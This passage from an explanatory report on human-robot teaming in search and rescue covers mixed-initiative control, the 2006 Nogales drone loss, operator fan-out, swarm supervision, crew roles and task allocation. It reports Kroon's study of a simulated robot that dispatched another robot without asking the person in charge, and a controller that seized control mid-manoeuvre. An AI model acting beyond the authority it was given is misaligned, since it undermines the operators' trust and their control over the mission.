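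They tested this version in a simulated maze with 16 people. Artificial sensor noise disrupted the autonomous driving in one part of the maze, and in another the operators had to compare pictures of rotated shapes while the robot waited for attention. With mixed initiative, operators finished in 374 seconds on average, compared with 419 when only the operator could switch, and rated the work as less demanding.

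The comparison is biased in the controller's favour because the same people had done the operator-only runs seven months earlier, so they had already practised when they tried mixed initiative. The controller also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, and none at all for four of the 16 people. It is hard to believe that so few switches saved 45 seconds. They may have helped indirectly, since one participant remarked that a neglected robot would "at least" do something meaningful. Runs in which the operators couldn't switch at all are better evidence that the controller could recognise trouble. It completed those runs in 392 seconds with about three switches each, though practice may have helped here too.

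Chiou and colleagues then ran an experiment with a real robot in a university building. Twelve people used it to search for hazard signs and stuffed animals, with a meerkat representing a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. This time the researchers varied the order of the conditions, so practice could not favour one of them.

| Who could change the mode | Average time | Mode changes per run |
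|---|---|---|
| Nobody, teleoperation only | 366 s | None |
| The operator | 328 s | 9.1 |
| The operator or the controller | 350 s | 15.1 |

Operators who could switch for themselves were clearly faster than those limited to teleoperation. Adding the controller brought no clear gain over either arrangement, though with 12 people the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Average results were better with the controller than with teleoperation alone, but not better than when operators did the switching themselves.

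### Fighting over the controls

The extra mode changes in the last row come largely from what Chiou and colleagues call conflict for control. For example, an operator had set the middle of an office as the goal, then saw a hazard sign and drove closer to read it. The controller detected that the robot was making no progress towards its goal and switched to autonomous driving. The operator, halfway to the sign, switched back. A built-in pause of a couple of seconds after each change was too short to prevent this. Runs in which the controller switched modes more often also took longer, but this could equally be because it switched more often for operators who were struggling.

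Neither the controller nor the operator was malfunctioning, but the controller still had the old goal when the operator had a new one, and joypad movements were the only evidence of the change. The design depended on the operator being willing to give up control and on whoever received it being able to do better. Neither condition held in these moments. The CSIRO operator who steered a robot into a steep corridor made the opposite mistake by overriding software that had better information.

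Chiou and colleagues propose that the controller try to infer the operator's goal, and that either side be able to refuse a change mid-manoeuvre. Better self-assessment by the robot might also help. *Variable autonomy for human-robot teaming* (Theodorou, Chiou and colleagues, 2024) summarises work by Conlon and others in which the robot keeps checking how well its internal model matches what is happening. If the match gets worse, the robot makes a fuller estimate of its chances of completing the task and reports it to the operator, who then sets the level of autonomy. This is somewhat slower but avoids conflict between the operator and the robot over control.

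A robot that makes a decision reserved for a person may also lose that person's trust. *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether the robot can regain trust by giving up some of its authority. Thirty participants each led a simulated rescue with two robots. One searched by itself but had to ask the participant before using the other, which took orders from the participant. After about four minutes, the searching robot sent the other one to a job without asking, then promised to do better. For half the participants, it also lowered its own autonomy, recommending actions instead of announcing them, and offered a button that would bar it from working with the other robot.

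Average trust scores in the group that got only a promise fell from 66 before the incident to 60 just after it and 59 at the end. In the group that also got the change of authority, they fell from 64 to 62 to 55. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and average trust did not recover in either group. Nine of the 15 people who had the button used it. Kroon suggests the button may have kept reminding them of the incident, and it also gave them one more thing to manage.

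Kroon's results don't rule out repairing trust by lowering autonomy. The groups were small and came from Kroon's own social network, and the simulation slowed down badly as it ran, which may have made participants impatient with the robot. The violation was also rather mild, as the robot was still rescuing people. Some participants felt betrayed, but others liked its assertiveness, and one reported that the robots had "acted and performed 100% on my decisions". A limit that people set beforehand may work better than one the robot offers afterwards. Users of Friday, for example, could forbid it to act alone in situations they chose, such as the last five minutes before a meeting.

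### The drone lost near Nogales

A handover of control can also fail when everyone agrees to it. Early on 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection lost a Predator B, a surveillance drone with a 66-foot wingspan, in the Arizona desert. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the loss to a change of seats during the flight.

The crew flew the drone from a ground station with two nearly identical consoles. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, sat at the first, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the second. Both consoles had a condition lever, but its function depended on what the console was controlling. On the console flying the drone, the lever let fuel through in the forward position and cut it off in the middle one. On the camera console, it adjusted the iris, and the middle position locked the iris, so the lever was usually in the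 middle.

NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives the sequence:

1. The pilot took over the flight at 3 a.m. Shortly afterwards a screen on the first console went blank, and when it came back the data on it had frozen.
2. He told the agent that he needed the second console. The agent got up and left the ground station.
3. The checklist required somebody at each console, and required the pilot to set the levers on the second to match the first before switching. He was in a hurry, did not use the checklist and did not match the levers.
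4. He switched control to the second console. Its condition lever was in the middle, which now meant "cut off the fuel", and the engine stopped.
5. He saw that the drone was losing height but did not know why. According to the avionics technician, he said that the second console had frozen too.
6. He and the technician shut down the ground transmitter, so that the drone would begin the automatic routine for a lost radio link. The routine called for a climb to 15,000 feet, but the drone had no engine power.
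7. The pilot's former instructor came in from another building and saw that the levers were in the wrong positions. By then the drone had sunk too low for the radio to reach it.

The aircraft crashed within 100 yards of a house, and nobody was hurt. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised what was wrong. The second console had never frozen, but its main display was not showing him engine data, because a camera operator doesn't need it. The system also used the same warning tone for every fault, and the technician mistook it for a sign that the satellite link had been lost.

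The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor from the ground station. Customs and Border Protection had approved him to fly only with an instructor present. He had 27 hours on this type of drone, and his training record showed that he had not completed the exercises in handing over control. The board also listed the repeated console failures as a factor. There had been nine in three months, including two before take-off that day, and the crew usually responded by turning the power off and on again.

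The design deserves more of the blame than the formal cause gives it, because skipping one checklist item turned a camera setting into a command to stop the engine. The same thing had happened in 2004 to a similar drone that the Coast Guard was flying, but that crew restarted the engine. After the Nogales crash, engineers proposed that the system should block a transfer of control while the levers on the two consoles are set differently. Such a check works even when the pilot is in a hurry, which matters because people generally change consoles in an emergency.

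The case also shows that a handover has to include information about the aircraft's state. The pilot received control without this information, and he didn't know what the levers in front of him were already commanding. Search teams run the same risk whenever one operator relieves another, or takes a drone back from its autopilot with the sticks in an unexpected position.

### When the radio link fails

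The Nogales crew cut the link on purpose because they trusted the automatic routine more than a console they believed was broken. Usually the link fails unintentionally, and authority passes to the machine by default. No one can take control back until contact returns, so the machine's actions depend on instructions loaded earlier.

The Predator's lost-link instructions were fairly typical. When the drone lost its link, it turned to a preset heading, went to full power and climbed for 51 seconds, unless it was already near or above its preset altitude. It then flew to a point 2.5 nautical miles away on that heading and followed a loop of stored waypoints until the crew regained contact. It could not land by itself, so if the crew never regained contact, it would run out of fuel and crash along the loop.

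A contractor had chosen the waypoints from satellite pictures on a public website, some up to three years old. The NTSB found that neither the contractor nor the agency had checked by other means that the route avoided populated areas. Pilots also did not fully understand the routine. One set the altitude at take-off and did not raise it when the drone moved to an area that needed a higher one. The board recommended routes that avoid people, a safe place to crash, and training in what the aircraft would do.

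Others, such as air traffic controllers, also have to know the plan for lost contact. SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006* reports that controllers expected the drone to follow the course it had flown after earlier link failures, at 15,000 feet. Instead it was gliding down through airspace that nobody had closed to other aircraft. A routine for lost contact is also of limited use if it assumes that everything else still works. To save its battery, the drone had switched off its transponder, which reports position and height to controllers, and its satellite link, a backup that could still have carried simple commands. The engine could not restart automatically either, because that required the satellite system.

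A small search drone that loses its signal has easier options. It can climb until the signal returns, fly home, or finish its pattern and store the pictures. Climbing often makes sense in a canyon, where rock blocks the signal, but a helicopter may be flying above. The incident commander needs to know which option the drone will take, because if it flies home without alerting anyone, everyone will believe it searched a strip of ground that it missed.

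The drone also needs to distinguish a busy operator from a dead link. In the worked example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the link was down when the drone sent its question. After 50 seconds of silence, that chance rises to 20 percent, because a working link would probably have brought a reply by then. Allowing for this shortens the best wait from 50 seconds to about 41. An automatic acknowledgement from the operator's console would help more. It would show that the question got through, so the drone could wait the full 50 seconds. Without an acknowledgement, the drone could immediately start whatever the team has authorised it to do alone.

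## How many robots one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. A drone that needs the operator's attention may have to wait while the operator deals with another drone. Each drone added to a search lengthens the wait for the others, and beyond a certain number an extra drone adds almost nothing to the search.

### Neglect time and interaction time

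Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it to restore acceptable performance.

Suppose a search drone can fly its pattern for 60 seconds before it needs the operator, who then spends 15 seconds checking a picture or redirecting it. While that drone works alone, the operator has 60 seconds free, which is enough for four more drones at 15 seconds each. Counting the first drone as well gives

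fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 60/15 + 1 = 5

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* also describes this as attention demand, the share of a person's attention that one robot takes up. Here each drone takes up 15 seconds in every 75, or a fifth, so five drones take up all of the person's attention.

Interaction time is hard to measure because an operator can be thinking about a drone without touching any control. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measure fan-out and how long a robot stays active, and calculate interaction effort from those.

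The figure of five leaves out the time it takes to switch between drones. On each switch, the operator has to work out which side of the canyon the drone is on and what it has already covered. If that takes 10 seconds, a visit lasts 25 seconds, and fan-out drops to 60/25 + 1 = 3.4, or three whole drones. A display that halved the 10 seconds would raise fan-out to 4. Better autonomy would achieve the same gain if it let the drone fly alone for 75 seconds instead of 60. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) likewise treats the operator's free time as a result of both the robot's autonomy and the design of the interface.

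Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that any forecast of an operator's capacity has to include the time vehicles spend waiting. A vehicle waits while the operator solves its problem, is busy with other vehicles, or has yet to notice or understand that it needs help. More automation should shorten the first two waits. But Cummings and Mitchell found that the third wait alone cut predicted capacity by 36 percent, even in a highly automated system where the operator only had to deal with exceptions. The 10 seconds in the example cut it by 32 percent.

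### When several drones need help at once

The simple formula also assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. In a real search, two drones may find warm patches within the same few seconds, after a minute in which none of them needed anything. One drone then has to wait, because the operator couldn't use the idle minute to check patches that hadn't been found yet.

A standard queueing calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around their averages (again following an exponential distribution), each drone runs into trouble independently, and the operator deals with requests one at a time. For N drones, let r be interaction time divided by neglect time. The chance that exactly n drones need attention is then proportional to

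N! / (N − n)! × rⁿ

With five drones and 15-second visits, r is 0.25, and the values for n from 0 to 5 are 1, 1.25, 1.25, 0.94, 0.47 and 0.12. They add up to 5.02, so no drone needs attention 1/5.02, or 20 percent, of the time. The operator is busy for the other 80 percent, which is 48 seconds in each minute and enough for 3.2 visits. Each visit lets a drone work alone for an average of one minute, so on average 3.2 drones are working alone at any moment, compared with four under the simple formula. On average, one of the five is waiting for the operator.

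| Drones | Working alone, 15 s visits | Average wait | Working alone, 25 s visits | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 7 s | 1.8 | 18 s |
| 5 | 3.2 | 19 s | 2.3 | 48 s |
| 8 | 3.9 | 49 s | 2.4 | 115 s |

If each visit takes 25 seconds, going from five drones to eight raises the average number working by little more than 0.1 and more than doubles the wait. The commander would do better to assign the extra three to someone else.

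Even these figures may be optimistic, because drones in the same search tend to run into trouble at the same time. Fog in the canyon affects all of them, and they may depend on the same radio relay. However, a drone waiting for the operator can still be useful if it can continue its search pattern in the meantime.

The number of drones also affects how long each should wait before deciding for itself. The earlier example with the 50-second limit assumed that the operator took 60 seconds on average to reply. With five drones and 25-second visits, a reply takes about 73 seconds, including 48 seconds in the queue. A team that adds drones should therefore probably shorten the limit, and the drones will then make more of the decisions even if nobody changes their autonomy level.

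### One command for many robots

Fan-out assumes that the operator attends to robots one by one. Swarm designers try to avoid this by letting the operator direct the whole group with a single command. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a person marks on a map the areas that robots should explore and those they should avoid. Each robot plans its own route so that the group spends the most time in the places the person marked as most important. The same drawing works for five robots or 50, and it still works if some drop out. Meyer and colleagues demonstrated this with up to 50 simulated robots and with a smaller team in the field.

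If drawing one command takes 15 seconds and directs 50 robots, the interaction time per robot is 0.3 seconds and the formula gives a fan-out of 201. That number is meaningless, because robots still get stuck individually. Suppose each of 100 robots needs help once an hour, and each case takes 25 seconds, including the time to switch to that robot. That is about 42 minutes of work per hour, which one person might just manage. At two failures per robot per hour, it is 83 minutes, which is impossible. The limit for a swarm therefore depends mainly on how often its automation fails, rather than on how fast the operator can draw commands.

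### One commander and about 100 robots

The best-known field evidence comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms of small drones and ground robots in towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team at the programme's final exercise, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

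The commander stood in a room out of sight of the swarm, wearing a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. Much of the work was launching parts of a prepared plan. The commander could also order a "tactic", such as surveying a building, and the software would assign nearby vehicles to it. The vehicles planned their own routes and flew home when their batteries ran low. Two people took turns as commander, and both had helped to develop the system.

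Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Neural networks turned the readings into scores for mental, physical, listening and speaking effort, which the researchers combined into one figure from 0 to 100, counting 60 or more as overload. About every ten minutes, the commander also rated effort, stress and fatigue aloud.

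Over 12 shifts, about 3 percent of usable estimates (377 of 12,181) were in the overload range. The share was 16 percent in the first 35 minutes of the shift when DARPA's guests came to watch and the team tried to launch everything at once.

The longest unbroken overload, on the following day, lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, when the mobile network was failing and the commander was struggling to get commands through to just 30 simulated vehicles. Both commanders also complained about having to pick vehicles individually. One felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose, since it might launch a real drone instead of a simulated one while people were in the launch area. When position reports arrived half a minute late, the same commander recalled, "We were flying blind." Workload seems to have depended less on the number of vehicles than on whether the commander could leave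 them alone.

The 3 percent is a weak estimate that could be too low or too high. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues could not measure visual effort in what was largely a visual job. They instead used a fixed average from a model of a person supervising one large drone, and that average doesn't rise when there is suddenly too much to look at. Stress also raises heart rate and breathing, which pushed the score for physical effort too high, so some of the "overload" on the guests' day may have been nerves. All 12,181 estimates come from two people who knew the system better than any fire service's operators would.

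For search and rescue, the targets are a bigger problem. They were printed markers that simple software could read, whereas a lost hiker under a bush carries no marker. The commander also had no live video, because the pictures were poor and the vehicles were often out of contact. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition, or even a few video feeds, could increase the commander's workload. They report that the commanders completed their missions, but they measured workload, which doesn't show how much the swarm overlooked.

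The figure of 100 also needs qualifying. On the guests' day, the team had 91 real vehicles ready and got 74 of them moving in the first 35 minutes. After 30 simulated vehicles joined, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, though not all at once. The largest shift had 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles. Its two commanders divided the town between them and deployed 110 vehicles. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* reports up to 250 vehicles at once, with one commander for each group.

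### Swarms that change size

A search rarely keeps the same number of drones for long, since some go back for batteries and others join late. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. Across two online studies, 34 participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flocking across a screen. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

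In the first study, with 16 people, the swarm had between 4 and 20 drones and changed by at most two from one clip to the next. After a small reduction, people tended to rate the work as hard as, or harder than, when the swarm had been that size all along. After a small increase, they tended to rate it as equally hard or easier. Accuracy hardly changed. One participant described the drop in numbers as "a bit of a relief", though the ratings suggest the relief was incomplete.

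The second study, with 18 people, used swarms of 8 to 24 drones and changed their size by up to 16. When the size changed by eight or more, the effect on workload ratings disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and rose slightly after reductions. Hunt and colleagues conclude that a big change shocks people into starting afresh. They suggest that designers could use large changes to clear the workload left over from a bigger swarm.

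That advice goes well beyond the data. Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from its normal level, but the differences got smaller instead. They count this as support for a shock effect, but participants may have been rating each clip by its size. The patterns are also differences between averages in small groups.

Watching a seven-second clip is very different from supervising a mission. The participants gave no orders, had no radio to answer and knew that one drone would always vanish. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most of this monitoring, and that a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with unexpected problems. The studies give a reason to test whether an operator who has just lost two drones is ready for new work, and whether it is wise to give someone eight more at once. There is little other evidence.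 *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, by Steane, Oakes and colleagues, reviewed 55 papers on people working with swarms and found very little guidance for designers.

### Vehicles per commander and people per vehicle

"One person, 100 robots" describes the number of vehicles per commander. A fire service paying for the operation also needs to know the total number of staff per vehicle, which can be very different.

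The OFFSET commander had help from safety spotters in the field and a team member who ran the software that passed commands to the vehicles. Others laid out the swarm and changed batteries, and someone walked through the launch area with a device that reactivated drones the exercise had disabled. A colleague told the commander which tactics to order, and the experimenter relayed radio messages. Adams and colleagues don't give a headcount, so readers can't calculate the second ratio from their paper.

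The drones flew for 10 to 20 minutes on a charge. Keeping 80 of them in the air with 15-minute batteries would take 320 battery changes an hour. At one minute per change, changing batteries alone would occupy more than five people full-time.

Job titles can also obscure how many people run a swarm. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided its people into five roles. A separate operator, rather than the "swarm commander", directly commanded the swarm.

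A more recent demonstration shows how far apart the two ratios can be. In May 2026, near Ottawa, one mission commander directed an autonomous Cessna 150 aeroplane and an autonomous Bell 412 helicopter in a mock rescue. The Cessna, from the Canadian company Ribbit, searched for a simulated missing person and adjusted its route using information from the other aircraft. After the Cessna found the person, the helicopter carried out a simulated evacuation while the aeroplane kept watch overhead. Several virtual drones also took part, according to *Autonomous Cessna 150, Helicopter Team Up in Rescue Test* (Ryan, 2026).

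Each aircraft also had a safety pilot aboard. One commander therefore supervised two real aircraft, but the test needed at least three people, more than if each aircraft had flown with a single pilot. Safety pilots are a sensible precaution in a test and may eventually become unnecessary. Ryan, relying on Ribbit's announcement, doesn't report how often they had to step in, which a rescue service would need to know before removing them.

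Researchers are testing far fewer than 100 aircraft per supervisor where the aircraft have to share the sky with ordinary traffic. In a simulation that NASA and the aircraft maker Wisk completed in 2026, one person on the ground supervised three autonomous aircraft on fixed routes and talked to air traffic controllers about each of them. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) lists the right things to measure, including delays, response times and workload, but gives no results.

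### One operator for many drones?

Some police forces send drones to emergency calls. Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, argues that better reliability, autonomous flight and specialised aircraft could let agencies expand this work without adding one operator for every drone (Lawrence, 2026, *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*).

This forecast is plausible and rather modest, since two drones per operator would make it true. Whether one operator could supervise five or ten depends on what the operator does once a drone arrives. Suppose a police drone flies itself to a call in two minutes, an officer watches its video for ten, and it flies itself home in another two. The neglect time is 4 minutes and the interaction time 10, so fan-out is 4/10 + 1 = 1.4. Even perfect autonomous flight barely helps, because flying takes only 4 of the 14 minutes. If software watched the video and needed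 the officer for only one of the 14 minutes, fan-out would be 14.

The hiker search has the same problem, because the operator watches the whole picture as well as the software's marks. That leaves no neglect time, so the fan-out is one. To supervise five drones, the operator would have to stop watching the whole picture and look only at what the software marks. A commander who asks for more drones per person is therefore trusting the software not to miss the hiker, perhaps without realising it.

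An agency can truthfully claim one operator for many drones if it counts the drones it owns rather than those in the air. Suppose a police force keeps five drones on rooftops, and each flies 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two or more will be in the air at once only about 8 percent of the time. One operator can cover the rest with a fan-out of one, as long as a second person is on call and the law allows the arrangement. But emergencies cluster, and a flood or large fire would bring out all five drones together. The force would then need most of the operators it had saved.

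## Roles in the response team and who commands whom

Fan-out accounts only for the operator's attention. A search drone also needs people to study its pictures, watch for other aircraft and change its batteries, and one person must be able to tell all the others to stop. A small drone can therefore occupy several people, who need to know whose instructions to follow.

### Why one small aircraft took three people

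After Hurricanes Katrina and Wilma in 2005, a research team used small remotely piloted helicopters to inspect damaged buildings. Murphy, Pratt and Burke analysed eight days of this work, covering 14 missions and 38 flights, in *Crew roles and operational protocols for rotary-wing micro-UAVs in close urban environments* (2008). They concluded that each aircraft needed a pilot to fly it, a mission specialist to work the camera and interpret the images, and a flight director to run the crew and look after safety.

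The three jobs are hard to combine because each person has to look at something different. Close to a wall, the pilot has to watch the aircraft and the specialist has to watch the screen, so neither is likely to notice a bystander walking underneath. For safety, the crews also flew several short flights within sight instead of a single long one. Murphy and colleagues expected autonomy to allow more flights per mission and reduce pilot training, but thought safety concerns might prevent a smaller crew. Drones fly themselves far better now than in 2008, which makes the pilot's job easier but does little to keep bystanders clear. In an interview with Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025), Murphy recalled that her group had first assumed its robots would all be autonomous, then found that operations had to be cooperative.

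The mission specialist often works from a screen designed for the pilot, which shows battery voltage and flight time. A specialist who wants a different view has to ask the pilot to move the camera. In *Mission Specialist Human-Robot Interaction in Micro Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Peschel (2012) gave specialists a tablet for controlling the camera themselves. In two field studies, 26 emergency responders with no experience of small drones took part in 52 trials at a staged derailment of a chemical train.

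In the first study, responders captured more images and felt more confident under the old arrangement, in which they only watched a display and gave spoken directions, than with the tablet. Peschel recommended clearer feedback on the tablet and less delay in the aircraft's response. In the second study, which used a different aircraft, most responders felt more confident and comfortable when they controlled the camera and talked to the pilot. Feeling more confident doesn't mean they would overlook fewer casualties. Responders using the tablet still needed a separate pilot.

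Many responders may prefer to let someone else drive the robot. In *How robots are changing disaster response and recovery*, an interviewee from Roboticists Without Borders, a programme that lends robots and trained crews to disaster responders, describes the usual arrangement as "We'll drive and you tell us what to do." The interviewee also says that two people looking at a robot's pictures are "nine times better" than one, because each catches things the other misses. That figure is too imprecise for planning a crew, and at the World Trade Center even many viewers missed human remains.

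### Who can stop what

The table gives one possible division of posts for the missing hiker. In a small team, one person may hold several of them.

| Post | Main decisions | What this person can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | Which canyon to search, and whether to send rescuers | The whole operation |
| Flight director | Whether and when to fly | Any flight |
| Pilot | How to fly the drone, or when to take over from its autopilot | The current manoeuvre |
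| Mission specialist | Where to point the camera, and which warm patches to report | Nothing directly |
| Safety observer | Whether people or other aircraft are too close | Any flight, by calling a halt |
| Maintainer | Whether a drone is fit to fly | The take-off of an unfit drone |
| Leader of the ground party | The party's route, and whether the slope is safe | The party's advance |

The leader of the ground party is the most likely to have too little authority. Rescuers beside an aircraft may be the first to see that its rotors are blowing stones onto the hiker, but they cannot control it. They need a radio call that requires the pilot to back off at once, without going through the commander.

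Much of the work in a drone operation takes place before and after the flight. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), which sets standards for US wildfire agencies, lists tasks for a drone position that include surveying the area to see whether the assigned objectives are feasible, finding landing zones and hazards, planning how to handle the data, and preparing for the next shift. If a service gives all these tasks to the pilot, that person may be unable to run the operation alone, even if they can fly the drone.

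There is no standard crew size. In a review of crewing and staffing that drew on 76 articles, the FAA generally found that operational needs should determine the crew, and that automation is quickly changing what its members do.

### Commanders who don't touch the controls

In DARPA's OFFSET programme, the team at Northrop Grumman separated command of the mission from operation of the swarm. Over five large field experiments, it settled on five posts, giving each person about as much responsibility as one person could handle without being overloaded. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes them as follows:

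- **Swarm commander.** Sets the objectives, makes the plan and changes it as the mission develops. The commander can follow events in the control software but doesn't directly command the swarm.
- **Swarm operator.** Turns the plan into orders for the swarm, reports what the swarm finds and recommends tactics to the commander.
- **Swarm health engineer.** Monitors the radio network and the condition of each vehicle, and fixes faults remotely. The operator can ask the engineer to command a single vehicle.
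- **Field operations officer.** Runs launches, recovery, repairs and safety on the ground.
- **Field support staff.** Recover the vehicles and prepare them to go out again, under the field operations officer.

In November 2021, one user controlled 174 vehicles in this team's system, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The health engineer's role helps explain how this was possible, because the operator could hand stuck robots over to someone else.

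The other OFFSET team, whose commanders' estimated workload was in the overload range only about 3 percent of the time, combined the top two posts. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), a single swarm commander deployed and managed the whole swarm. In Oregon State University's account, Adams compares this person to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments. The job of "swarm commander" therefore included giving the swarm orders in this team but not in the first. Two fire services that merged their drone crews could easily misunderstand each other if they also used the same title for different jobs.

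Combining the posts saves a conversation every time the plan changes, but separating them keeps the commander from becoming absorbed in one vehicle's problems while the rest of the mission goes on. For the hiker search, separation seems the better choice because the incident commander also has to deal with a helicopter, a ground party and the man's companion. The separation only works if the commander respects it. A commander who tells the pilot to "try that gully" has taken control of the drone from the flight director, who may have just told the helicopter that the gully is clear.

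### Robots that bid for tasks

When an operator orders a swarm to scan an area, software usually decides which vehicle goes where. In Northrop Grumman's system, software splits the area into regions, and the robots carry software for bidding on tasks. In the simplest kind of auction, the system announces a task, each robot calculates how much effort the task would take and bids that amount, and the lowest bidder gets it.

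Suppose two drones can each check one warm patch, and they bid the number of minutes they need to get there.

| | Patch by the boulder | Patch by the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Drone B | 3 minutes | 8 minutes |

If the system auctions the boulder first, drone A wins with a bid of 2. Drone B then has to take the stream, so the searchers wait eight minutes for the second picture. Swapping the assignments would have given the searchers both pictures within three minutes. Each drone bid correctly, but the system assigned the first task without taking the next one into account.

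A central planner could avoid this mistake by comparing both assignments, but it needs information from the whole team, which is a serious weakness in a canyon with poor radio contact. Francos and Bruckstein (2023) explain in *On the role and opportunities in teamwork design* that distributed methods may produce poorer plans because each robot has only local information, but they need less communication and respond faster as the team grows and conditions change.

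In *Hierarchical MPC Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Search and Rescue Robots* (Yazıcıoğlu, 2025), each robot makes its own schedule, keeping enough energy to return, and a coordinating program then resolves conflicts between the schedules. The method describes robots by what they can do and sense instead of giving them fixed roles, so a drone could search in the first hour and relay radio signals in the next. In simulated missions, teams using the method finished faster than teams without cooperation in every scenario. This is encouraging, though teams without cooperation are a fairly weak baseline.

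*Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* describes another method, which uses no bids. Software represents each role as a token and passes it around the network until it reaches an available team member who is capable enough. This requires little communication, but the first acceptable candidate may not be the best. In the example, the boulder token might happen to reach drone B first, which would produce the better assignment.

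### Matching tasks to people as well as robots

An operator can't readily calculate the chance of recognising a man under a bush the way a drone can calculate its flying time. In the method Ali and colleagues call artificial trust, the robot estimates that chance, p, from its upper and lower bounds on each team member's ability, as described earlier.

The full method also allows for the harm that a failure does. If success is worth V, failure does harm L, and using the team member costs c, then

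expected reward = p × V − (1 − p) × L − c

In the earlier example, the software (p = 0.5, c = 10) narrowly beat the operator (p = 0.75, c = 40) when a correct answer was worth 100 points and a wrong one carried no penalty. If a wrong answer instead carries a penalty of 100 points, the software's expected reward falls to 50 − 50 − 10 = −10 and the operator's to 75 − 25 − 40 = 10, so the operator gets the task. Any penalty above 20 points is enough to change the result.

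Ali and colleagues left this penalty out of their simulations, but warn that it can matter where people may be hurt or killed. For a search team it may be the most important number in the formula. It can't be estimated from data on the team's abilities, so someone has to decide how much worse it is to mistake a hiker for a rock than to take another minute of the operator's time.

### When the estimates are wrong

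Ali and colleagues ran ten simulations of 500 tasks each to test how well the robot learns a person's abilities. The team's median success rate was 77 percent when the robot started with no knowledge of its human partner, 80 percent when it already knew the person's abilities, and 66 percent when it assigned tasks at random. After the person had done 20 tasks, the robot's bounds on the person's abilities were already fairly close to the true values.

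However, twenty tasks is a lot for one night's search, and the robot also needs feedback on whether the operator was right. If the operator labels a patch as a deer and nobody walks over to check, the robot can't learn from that label.

An early mistake can also permanently lower the robot's estimate of an operator. Suppose the robot estimates the operator's ability at between 0.5 and 0.9. The operator, distracted by the radio, misjudges an easy picture, and the robot lowers the range to between 0.2 and 0.5. The operator's estimated chance of success on a patch that requires 0.6 is now zero, so the robot stops assigning such patches to the operator, who then has no chance to prove the estimate wrong. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A team could reduce it by testing its operators before the mission, or by having them judge a few patches regardless of the estimate.

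A wrong initial estimate of the person's abilities has less obvious effects. A rival method that started with an estimate 0.1 too high completed 79 percent of tasks, against 77 percent for the learning robot, but earned a slightly lower total reward because it lost more to penalties for human failures. Part of the difference in reward is an artefact of how the researchers counted the tasks that the rival method discarded as impossible for both the person and the robot. They counted each one at random as a failure by the person or by the robot, and the person's failures carried a larger penalty.

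### When a person declines

Ali and colleagues leave disagreement between people and the robot to future work. A rescue team needs a way to handle it, because a rescuer may refuse for a good reason that the software cannot represent. For example, the ground party's leader may know that a gully floods after rain or that two members of the party are exhausted.

The software should at least record refusals separately from failures. If it lowers its estimate of a climber's ability because the climber refused to cross loose rock, it penalises good judgement and will send someone more reckless next time. It also needs a rule for what to do after a refusal. In the example with the penalty, if the operator declines the warm patch, the only remaining candidate is the software, whose expected reward is −10. Assigning it the task would be worse than leaving the task undone, so the software should refer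 the decision to the incident commander.

### What changes when a robot joins the team

Researchers increasingly describe these machines as teammates. *Working in a Heartbeat* (2025) considers AI teammates for search and rescue in the context of research on people and AI that depend on one another to reach a shared goal. Experiments can help determine whether a machine can fill a teammate's role.

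In *When robots reshape teams*, Spenceley and Mehta (2026) replaced one member of a search team with a robot and recorded the brain activity of the others. The 42 participants, mostly young adults, worked in pairs of strangers (the paper gives both 21 and 22 as the number of teams). In each pair, a mission commander led the team and logged victims, while a safety officer monitored gas levels and judged whether rooms were safe to enter. A navigator told them how to reach victims when asked. The teams searched a virtual building for three minutes at a time. In some searches the navigator was a researcher posing as another participant, and in others it was a robot that a researcher secretly controlled from behind a curtain so that its advice was equally good.

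Teams found an average of 4.7 victims with the human navigator and 4.2 with the robot, a difference that could easily be chance. Reported mental effort and trust in the team as a whole didn't clearly change either. But mission commanders trusted the robot navigator less, and teams with the robot stood still for about six seconds per search to discuss what to do, compared with one second for teams with the human. That is only about 3 percent of a search, though it might add up in a longer mission with harder choices.

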